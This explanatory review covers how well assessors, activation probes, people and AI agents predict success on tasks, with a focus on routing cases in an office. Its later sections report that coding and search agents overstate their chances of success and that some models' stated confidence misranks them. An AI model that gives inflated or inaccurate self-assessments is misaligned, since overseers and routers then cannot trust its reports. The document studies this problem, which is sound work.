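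*Nature* published the study in 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The figures above come from the 2025 version. Microsoft's summary gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but this may be the AUROC, which is not the percentage of the assessor's predictions that are right. The AUROC was 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks.

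### Predictions from a model's internal activations

As a language model reads a question, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers called activations. An analyst can record them for a few thousand questions with known results, at the point where the model has read the question but has not begun to answer. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. For a new case, the prediction is:

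P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and c is a constant. The prediction takes almost no compute and is available before the model starts to answer. It also doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. But it requires access to the network's activations, which outside customers of commercial models rarely have, and w has to be fitted again for each new version of the model. The weights could also reflect superficial features of the training questions, as seems to have happened with the embedding assessor. An office that wants to use this method should first test it on a kind of claim that it left out of the training data.

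*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's internal representations to rate the demands of a question. A small network estimates 16 of the ADeLe ratings from an open model's representation of the text, which replaces 16 separate requests to GPT-4o. The network rated all the questions in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, in under 20 minutes.

Bean and colleagues also used demand ratings to pick a small, varied set of test questions. A model's results on 0.25% of the leaderboard's questions predicted its full score with an average error of 3.2 points. This allows a quick first check of a new system, although the full score is itself only an average.

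### Tendencies as well as abilities

Some failures come from a tendency rather than a lack of ability. An overly suspicious AI model rejects valid claims, and an overly trusting one pays fraudulent ones, even if both detect the same evidence. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15, but an overcautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one chooses the 1% chance of $500.

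More ability always helps, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. The researchers therefore multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A × 1/(1 + e^−a(θ − l)) × 1/(1 + e^−a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the case. The slope a sets how quickly success falls off outside that range, and A scales the curve to peak at 1 in the middle.

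The researchers shifted the tendencies of models from six families, including their willingness to take risks and to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Tendencies estimated from one test predicted behavior on other tasks, and tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than either alone. A new prompt can probably shift an agent's tendencies without changing its abilities, which is another reason to retest an agent when its instructions change.

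### Matching ability profiles to jobs

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić et al., 2026) uses ability profiles to find out which kinds of office, factory and service work suit current AI systems. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate how much of each of 18 cognitive capabilities a question requires. The two models' ratings did not agree on two of the capabilities. Many of the other 16 often occurred together in the same questions, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight. They then estimated profiles for three Google and three OpenAI systems from the systems' results on 19,535 questions.

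To find out what jobs require, they surveyed employees in six areas of work, from warehousing to programming, and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by picking five capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. The points became weights in a suitability score:

Suitability = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × … × θ₈^w₈

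Here each θ is the system's level on one of the eight capabilities, and each w is the share of the points given to that capability. The logarithm of the score is the weighted average of the logarithms of the levels. On the logarithmic scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 4.25 for planning and 4.90 for integrating information, while Gemini 3 Flash has 2.37 and 5.06. For a hypothetical activity that depends equally on both capabilities, Pro scores 4.58 and Flash 3.72. For one that depends only on integrating information, the two systems score about the same, since the gap of 0.16 is well within the margin of error.

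The six profiles had similar shapes. Systems were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The activities were also similar. Employees gave most of their points to planning, knowledge, working memory, language and know-how in nearly every activity. Problem solving and decision making ranked at or near the top in all six areas of work.

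The estimated strengths and weaknesses depend heavily on the statistical model. The systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that require factual knowledge and 57% of those that require reasoning about the use of objects. These rates are so close because almost every question requires both, yet the model estimated levels of 5.6 for knowledge and 1.2 for object use. Prunty and colleagues tested the model on 20 simulated systems and recovered their true profiles well, with an average correlation of 0.84, but they generated and analyzed the simulated answers under the same assumptions. They also don't claim that level 4 on one capability is as demanding as level 4 on another. If the rubric for object use assigned high levels more readily than the one for knowledge, the estimated gap between the two abilities would change for every system alike.

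The suitability score is useful for deciding where to run a trial. A router can't use it directly because it is not a probability, so the router can't compare a score of 4.58 with reviewer A's 85%.

### Putting people and AI systems on one scale

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to give the ADeLe levels a meaning in terms of human performance. They define the level of a question by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

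Level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 5, a question that 20% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 4% can answer is at level 2. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each capability, which lets them convert levels on different scales into the same unit. By this measure, AI systems compare better with people in knowledge than in their other abilities.

Nobody has tested the world's population, so a language model estimates the worldwide success rate on a question from existing results, such as those of the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. The model is given the question, the success rate of the people who took the test, and descriptions of those people and of the world's population. Its estimate allows for things like age, schooling and how much adults forget. Romero and colleagues checked this approach by predicting the results of everyone who took a test from the results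 of a subgroup, and the best prompts had low errors. This check is weaker evidence for extrapolating to billions of people who have never taken such a test, many of whom have had little schooling.

The office needs to place A, B and the AI model on the same scale, which it can do directly by giving all three the same rated questions. It doesn't need to know how the world's population would do on insurance claims. Prunty and colleagues suggest a similar method for comparing workers with AI systems, although a person can answer only a small part of a test battery.

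A shared scale also requires that people and AI systems find the same things hard. Romero and colleagues cite research on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which measures of difficulty predicted AI failures well. They also cite METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds that AI success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. But in the mathematics test by Bhatt and colleagues, people did worse on college questions than on high-school ones, while Llama-3-70B did better. No single scale of difficulty can fit both results. Separate scales for knowledge and reasoning might fit both, if the college questions demanded more knowledge but less careful calculation.

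### One dimension or several

Some evidence suggests that AI systems differ mainly in overall strength. Earlier research cited by Bean and colleagues found a single dominant factor in model performance, which correlated strongly with model size. The similar shapes of the six workplace profiles also support this view.

The 15 profiles in the ADeLe study show more specialization. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason step by step before answering, even small ones, had an advantage in logic and in picking out relevant information. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model that doesn't reason this way, got 68.3% of all the questions right. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the size, got 69.8%. Despite these similar scores, the large model is probably the better choice for a question about obscure facts, and the small one for a logic puzzle.

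Specialization can matter even when overall strength is the dominant factor. Suppose that models' overall strength has a standard deviation of 2 units on the Rasch scale, and that each model's strength on a particular kind of case varies around its overall strength with a standard deviation of 0.5. Overall strength then accounts for 94% of the variance. Yet two models with the same overall strength would typically differ by about 0.7 units on a given kind of case, so where one had a 50% chance of success, the other might have 67%. Studies that include both tiny and huge models will almost inevitably find a dominant factor, but a router often chooses between candidates of similar strength.

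If accuracy depended only on a system's overall ability and a case's difficulty, the strongest system would be the most accurate on every case, and routing could save money but not improve accuracy. System G, with an ability of 3.9, would be more accurate than F, with an ability of 1.9, at every level of difficulty. On questions of difficulty −2, though, F would succeed 98% of the time and G 99.7%, so the office could leave those to F if it were much cheaper. To route cases this way, the office would need only one ability estimate for each system and one difficulty estimate for each case.

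When candidates are better at different kinds of cases, routing can also raise accuracy, but the office has to recognize what each case demands and estimate each candidate's ability separately for those demands. This extra work is probably not worthwhile when the candidates are all AI systems and one is far ahead of the rest. It is more likely to be worthwhile when the candidates are close in overall strength or include people, as in the insurance office.

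## How well people judge their own competence

Testing people on every kind of case takes time, so many offices ask them how good they are. Their answers contain some information about competence, but usually too little to choose one person over another.

### Self-ratings and performance

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The abilities included intelligence, languages, sports and medicine. The average correlation was 0.29, and the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. A later meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32.

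Under a simple linear model, a router should predict a person's performance by multiplying her self-rating, measured in standard deviations from the average, by the correlation between self-ratings and performance. Someone who rates herself 2 standard deviations above average will perform, on average, about 0.6 above. If self-ratings and performance are normally distributed, there is a 27% chance that she is below average. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A router that picked the person with the highest self-rating out of ten would get someone about 0.45 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.54 if it knew who was best.

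Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings are more accurate when they cover a specific domain, and when the task is objective, familiar or simple. Asking people how well they handle water damage claims should therefore work better than asking how well they handle claims in general. If self-ratings correlated with performance at 0.63, the person with the higher of two self-ratings would be the better performer 72% of the time. But self-ratings are least informative for complex and unfamiliar cases, where a router most needs help.

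Professional training doesn't seem to ensure that people judge their own competence well. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies, mostly of doctors, with 20 comparisons between self-ratings and an outside measure. Seven comparisons showed a positive relationship, and the other 13 showed little, no or an inverse relationship. In one study, 93 doctors and other clinicians gave injections to a model knee, and the more confident ones did slightly worse (correlation −0.25). In another, doctors who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox were better at it.

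Thirteen failures out of 20 are compatible with a correlation of 0.29, because the median study had only 50 participants, and a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.29 only a little over half the time. The studies also varied in quality, and it was clear in only one that the assessors didn't know how the doctors had rated themselves. Doctors are probably about as good at rating themselves as other people are.

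### Confidence on hard cases

A doctor's confidence could still help a router if she misjudges her overall ability, as long as she is less confident on the cases she is likely to get wrong. Meyer and colleagues tested this in 2013 by giving 118 American internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If a hospital had referred cases to a specialist whenever a doctor's confidence fell below 6, the typical doctor would have kept the harder cases.

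*Bold and Wrong*, an article from the medical malpractice insurer CRICO, reports that the doctors also generally did not seek more tests or consultations for the harder cases. They did ask for reference materials more often, but the more confident they were, the fewer tests they requested. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar result for hospital residents, who wanted extra resources for 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

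Confidence fell somewhat more among the 127 physiotherapists who assessed three virtual patients in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*. They were 76% confident on the easy case, 62% on the medium one and 63% on the difficult one, while 94%, 44% and 42% of them chose the most common diagnosis. If that diagnosis was correct each time, as seems likely, they were underconfident by 19 points on the easy case and overconfident by about 20 on the other two.

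Asking people how hard a case is may work better than asking how confident they are. The physiotherapists rated the difficult case harder than the medium one but were no less confident about it. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, dermatologists' accuracy on facial skin lesions roughly followed their difficulty ratings but not their confidence. The residents also rated the cases they got wrong as more complex. An office could easily ask reviewers both questions and check which answer better predicts their errors.

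### The Dunning–Kruger effect

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) makes the best-known claim about self-assessment, which is that the least competent people overestimate themselves the most. In one of its studies, people in the bottom quarter on a logical reasoning test scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. People in the top quarter underestimated their rank.

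Kruger and Dunning explained this as a "dual burden," in which people who lack a skill make mistakes and also can't recognize them. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and not see what is wrong with them.

The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that the same pattern would appear even if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves. Suppose that people at every level of skill follow the same rule, with some random error:

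Self-rated percentile = 60 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

The 60 represents people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, and the 0.3 represents a weak link between self-ratings and performance. The rule gives errors close to those in the later meta-analysis.

| | Actual percentile | Self-rating under the rule | Error under the rule | Error in the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
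| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 49 | +36 | +37 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 71 | −16 | −20 |

When self-ratings are only weakly related to performance, they cluster around a typical value, which is far too high for the worst performers and somewhat too low for the best. This is regression to the mean. Luck in the test adds to the effect, because the bottom quarter includes people who scored below their usual level. Burson, Larrick and Klayman reported in 2006 that the pattern can reverse. On tasks that seem very hard, people expect to rank low, so poor performers judge their rank about right and good performers place themselves far too low.

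Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, replied with evidence from real exams and competitions. In one study, 124 psychology students estimated their scores immediately after an exam worth 40 points. The bottom quarter thought they had scored 30.4 on average but had scored 22.2. The researchers used a second exam to estimate how much of the pattern came from luck in the first. Correcting for luck reduced the overestimate among poor performers only from 8.4 to 7.2 points, though it removed nearly all of the underestimate among the best. At a debate tournament, the bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their matches but had won 22%. In other studies, rewarding people for accurate self-assessment did not eliminate the overestimates.

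The reply shows that bad luck on the test is not the main cause, and that poor performers overestimate their scores as well as their rank. But it doesn't rule out the equal-insight explanation, because the rule above produces most of the pattern without any luck in the test.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the dual burden more directly. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure their skill, then 90 more, asking them to rate their confidence after each answer. The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared again. Weaker performers were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but no worse than expected given how little they knew about the answers. They were less confident than strong performers. The weakest averaged about 2.3 on a confidence scale from 1 to 4, the same as the strongest did on puzzles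 they got wrong. Differences in actual performance produced the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and differences in self-insight, if anything, slightly reduced it.

Poor performers overestimate themselves the most, and their confidence is a poorer guide to which of their answers are right. The idea that they have a special inability to recognize their own failings did not hold up, at least on this task. For a router, the first two findings matter much more than the dispute about their causes. In the psychology exam, the top and bottom quarters were 12.6 points apart in actual scores but only 2.5 points apart in their own estimates, so a router that took those estimates at face value would treat weak and strong candidates as nearly equal. It also can't rely on a weak reviewer's confidence to identify the cases that should go to someone else, so it needs test results for that reviewer on each kind of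 case.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that researchers have used "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means overrating one's own performance, as when a reviewer believes she got 90 of 100 claims right but got 80. Overplacement means overrating one's position relative to others, as when she thinks she is the best in the office but half her colleagues are better. Overprecision means being too sure of an estimate, typically by giving a range that is too narrow. In studies that ask people for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the truth, fewer than half of the ranges contain it.

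Overestimation and overplacement tend to occur on different tasks. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but think they did better. Moore and Healy explain this by assuming that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about everyone else's. Suppose someone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is very hard and she and everyone else get 1. Her impression is that it went terribly. If she gives that impression a weight of 75% when estimating her own score and 50% when estimating other people's, she arrives at:

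Own score = 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2

Others' score = 0.50 × 5 + 0.50 × 1 = 3

She has overestimated her score by a point and wrongly concluded that she did worse than everyone else. If everyone had scored 9, the same weights would have led her to guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others. Cautious guessing is enough to produce both mistakes, without any vanity.

Overestimation probably does the most harm to routing, particularly when some candidates overestimate more than others. In the insurance office, reviewer A gets 85% of unusual claims right and reviewer B gets 70%. If A reports 85% and B reports 90%, a router that relies on these reports sends all 200 unusual claims to B, and the office gets 30 fewer right each week. If both overstated by 10 points, A would still rank first, but the overstatement could still do harm when the reviewers are compared with an AI model whose estimate is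 accurate, or with a fixed threshold for referring cases. Because people overestimate most on hard cases, they are likely to keep cases they should refer to someone else.

Overplacement matters less if the router ranks the candidates itself instead of asking them how they rank. It matters more when reviewers choose their own claims, because a reviewer who keeps a claim is implicitly judging that no one else would handle it much better. Overprecision does the most damage when the decision is an estimate. A reviewer who is sure that a claim will cost between $40,000 and $60,000 gives the office no reason to ask for a second opinion. Moore and Healy note that when people state the probability that a single answer is right, overestimation and overprecision amount to the same thing.

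### Self-assessment with an AI assistant

Many people now work with AI, which makes it harder for them to judge how well they are doing. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on every question. On average, they got 13.0 right, about 3 more than people in an earlier study who answered the same questions without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right.

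Their estimates may have been based more on their opinion of ChatGPT than on their own work. Before starting, they predicted that ChatGPT would get 16.5 right on its own, the same as their later estimate for themselves. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared in their statistical model. In the raw averages, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. But the highest scorers got 16 of the 20 questions right, so they could have overestimated by at most 4. The clearest difference from the usual pattern is that even the highest scorers overestimated themselves.

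This first experiment had no comparison group of its own. The version published in October 2025 covers two experiments with about 500 people, half of whom worked without AI, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so carelessness is a less likely explanation.

For a router, the lack of variation in the estimates may be a bigger problem than how high they are. The three higher-scoring groups all gave estimates between 17.4 and 17.7. If every reviewer in an office relies on the same assistant, their self-reports may be a better guide to the assistant's ability than to who should get a claim. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI output separates people's visible performance from their own competence. An office should therefore ask reviewers for separate estimates of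 how well they would do with and without the assistant, and test both.

More recent evidence suggests that AI does not always distort self-assessment. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people in five groups predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. All five groups underestimated their scores. The group without AI was off by 0.93 questions and the group with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in discrimination, with an average AUROC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the ordinary assistant.

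The gap of 0.4 questions between those two groups is about twice its standard error, and as in the earlier result, self-estimates were higher with AI. But this is weak evidence, because it is only one of ten possible comparisons between five groups. The two studies also asked for different judgments. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to judge work they had just done with ChatGPT, while the 2026 participants made a prediction about a test.

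## How well AI agents predict their own success

An AI agent can estimate its chance of success on every case with almost no extra computation, so accurate estimates would be very useful to a router. In most experiments with coding agents, though, the estimates are far too high and only slightly better than random guessing at separating the tasks an agent will complete from those it will fail. Some of the newest models do better, at least when they answer questions.

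*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who tested in 2022 whether language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Later researchers went from testing whether models can predict if they know a fact to testing whether they can predict if they will complete a task with many steps.

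### How to get an estimate

One measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the three tokens of an answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the model would write exactly that answer about 68% of the time. But this number depends on wording as well as correctness, since a model might split its probability between "Ohio" and "the state of Ohio". Customers usually can't see these probabilities for closed models.

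A simpler method is to ask the model to estimate its chance of success as a percentage. This works with any model, before, during or after the attempt.

An office can also run the model several times and count how often the answers agree. If six of eight runs reject a claim, the estimated chance that rejection is correct is 75%. Eight runs take eight times as much computation as one, and a model that repeats the same mistake will get a high estimate for a wrong answer. Agreement is also hard to measure for code, because two very different programs can both be correct.

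*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, that searched the web to answer difficult questions. The confidence percentages that the models stated with their final answers had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 0.70 for the best measure based on token probabilities. On the two models also tested for agreement between runs, one of the best agreement measures averaged 0.82 using eight runs, while the stated percentage averaged 0.84 using only one. Asking a model for its confidence is therefore a sensible default, but the stated percentages were much too high, averaging 65% when only 31% of the answers were right.

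### Estimates before an attempt

Estimates made in advance are the most useful for routing because the router has them before anyone has spent time on the case. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) collected such estimates from GPT, Claude and Llama models on 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They told each model not to solve the task yet, warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences, and asked for its chance of success. The model then wrote the code in response to a separate request. The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved such a short task in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

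Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable GPT and Llama models were no less overconfident than weaker ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose. Their ability to distinguish successes from failures also seemed to improve, but most Claude models were still worse at this than several GPT and Llama models.

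In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran a similar test in October 2026 on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. The tasks came from two sets, of which TBLite is the easier. The researchers compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, then attempted each task up to 32 times. The researchers averaged the five estimates.

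| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on TBLite | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Mean estimate on TBLite | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Overconfidence on TBLite | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Mean estimate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

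A router that compared these averages would correctly choose GLM-5.2. But if it had only the two small models, it would choose Qwen3.5-9B, the worse of the two on both sets. On one task about an authentication server, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate on another task, where it predicted 18% and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts.

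Even GLM-5.2's estimates are of little use for predicting success on individual tasks. Its Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, while a constant estimate of 73% would have scored slightly better, at 0.20. Subtracting the 13 points of overconfidence from every estimate would improve the score only to about 0.19. GLM-5.2's success rate on past tasks would have been about as useful as its self-reports for deciding which of these tasks to give it.

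### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models become more realistic after they see their own failures. They offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, each for one BigCodeBench task. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code cost $1. The model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result before the next offer. The model could see all earlier contracts and results throughout.

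Half of the contracts were solvable. The researchers took 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed, and arranged the two types in all 2⁹ = 512 possible orders. (They replaced some tasks for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) The average profit depends on how well a model chooses:

Profit per contract = 0.5 × (share of solvable contracts accepted) − 0.5 × (share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

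A perfect judge would earn $0.50 per contract. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most, and earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. By the fifth contract, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, the right number. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates of its chance of success, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all of the Sonnet models. No model's average estimate fell to 50%, even though each model could complete only half of the tasks.

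The successful models mostly became stricter, without getting much better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model accepts 95% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones, and earns 2.5 cents per contract. If it raises its threshold until it accepts 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per contract without getting any better at telling them apart.

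The models' choices were reasonable given their estimates. Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all of a model's decisions fit a threshold: it accepted when its stated chance was above a certain level and declined otherwise. The threshold could depend on how much money the model had made so far. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

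Here w is the model's profit so far, and u(w) is how much that profit is worth to it, judging from its choices. If losing a dollar counts twice as much as gaining one, the threshold p is 67%. All the models were risk averse in this way, so a small drop in confidence could have a large effect on their decisions. At that threshold, a drop from 70% to 65% changes the decision from yes to no.

A model can act rationally on its estimates and still lose money if those estimates are too high. If a model estimates its chance of success on a contract at 80%, its expected profit by that estimate is 60 cents. If its real chance is 40%, it loses 20 cents on average. GPT-4.1 broke even because its gains on the contracts it could solve offset its losses on those it couldn't, but the same behavior would have lost money on a harder mix of tasks.

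### Estimates after an attempt

Kaddour and colleagues found little evidence that checking finished work is easier for AI agents than predicting success. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software that average 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, running on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success without being able to run the code. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it also saw the finished patch (the proposed code change). In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

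| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

If a router gave each task to the model that predicted the highest chance of success before attempting it, nearly all tasks would go to Gemini, which has the lowest success rate. The router would complete about 22 of the 100 tasks, compared with 35 if GPT got them all. Relying on consensus wouldn't help either, because all three models' advance predictions were on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

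For all three models, estimates made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after it, even though the agent had less information beforehand. This difference could easily be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. If there were no real difference, the earlier estimates would do better for all three models about one time in eight. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch did not help much.

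Prompting agents to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 12 to 15 points, at more than twice the cost per task. GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, by 11 and 12 points, so the search for bugs added no useful information. Simple recalibration, which corrects estimates statistically against known results, cut GPT's average gap between stated and actual success rates to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the bug prompt. But recalibration can't improve discrimination, so GPT's corrected estimates would still be of little use for identifying which patches work. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad patches (18 and 16 points) than for good ones (5 and 8 points). This suggests a real improvement, but neither model's difference was statistically significant.

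These AUROCs are much lower than the 0.85 that Li and colleagues found for final answers. This is probably more because Li's agents judged their own work after seeing what happened when they ran commands, while Kaddour's reviewers could only read. Software can't fully explain the difference, since three of Li's models also reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of terminal tasks. Suvarna and colleagues also found that logs of completed attempts help models choose among those attempts. When GLM-5.2 picked the most convincing of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task, its choice was right 65% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen3.5-9B's own picks and 42% for random picks.

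An AUROC can also mix two skills. One is recognizing hard tasks, which helps a router decide who should get a case. The other is recognizing a bad attempt at a given task, which helps it decide whether to accept the result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures the two separately for small, older Qwen2.5 agents in a simulated household. The agents' confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 for comparing different tasks, but only about 0.65 for comparing attempts at the same task. Counting the steps taken so far worked better for comparing attempts.

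### Estimates during an attempt

A router could save time if it could spot a failing attempt early and hand the case to someone else. Barkan and colleagues tested this with ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

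All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) had significantly better discrimination at the end than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to complete. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence on tasks they would fail slowly caught up. For several of these models, discrimination recovered when they reflected on the submitted work. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

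Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when a separate agent judged an unfinished attempt. Between the 25% and 75% points of the attempt, the mean estimated chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude. But it fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more for the successes, by 46 points compared with 38. A router that took cases away from Claude when its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful attempts at least as often as failing ones. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

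Agents that search the web give similarly poor early warnings. In the research by Li and colleagues, no measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their confidence halfway through may refer to an approach they later drop. Restarting the whole task when final confidence was low worked better than stepping in midway. On terminal tasks, however, halfway estimates had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Agents changed direction less often there, perhaps because commands alter files, which makes it harder to start again. An office should therefore test early warnings on its own work before using them to reassign cases.

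### Models released since mid-2026

Except for the October study of GLM-5.2, the main experiments on software tasks tested models that are now several generations old. Results for newer models come from different tasks and vary widely.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more overconfident than Anthropic's Fable 5 on questions that agents answer by looking up evidence. In the simpler version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 questions, with an average of 98.5%, but was right 83% of the time. Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 92%, and it was right 89% of the time. Fable 5 was also right more often when it stated at least 90% than when it stated 80% to 89%, so its confidence was useful for choosing which answers to check.

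Some new models underestimate their own accuracy. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), models had to guess who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time but stated an average confidence of 17.5%, and Opus 5.5 was right 17% of the time and stated 15%. GPT-6.1 Sol was overconfident by 3 percentage points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% but was right only 5% of the time. A router that chose the model with the highest stated confidence would pick DeepSeek, by far the least accurate of the four.

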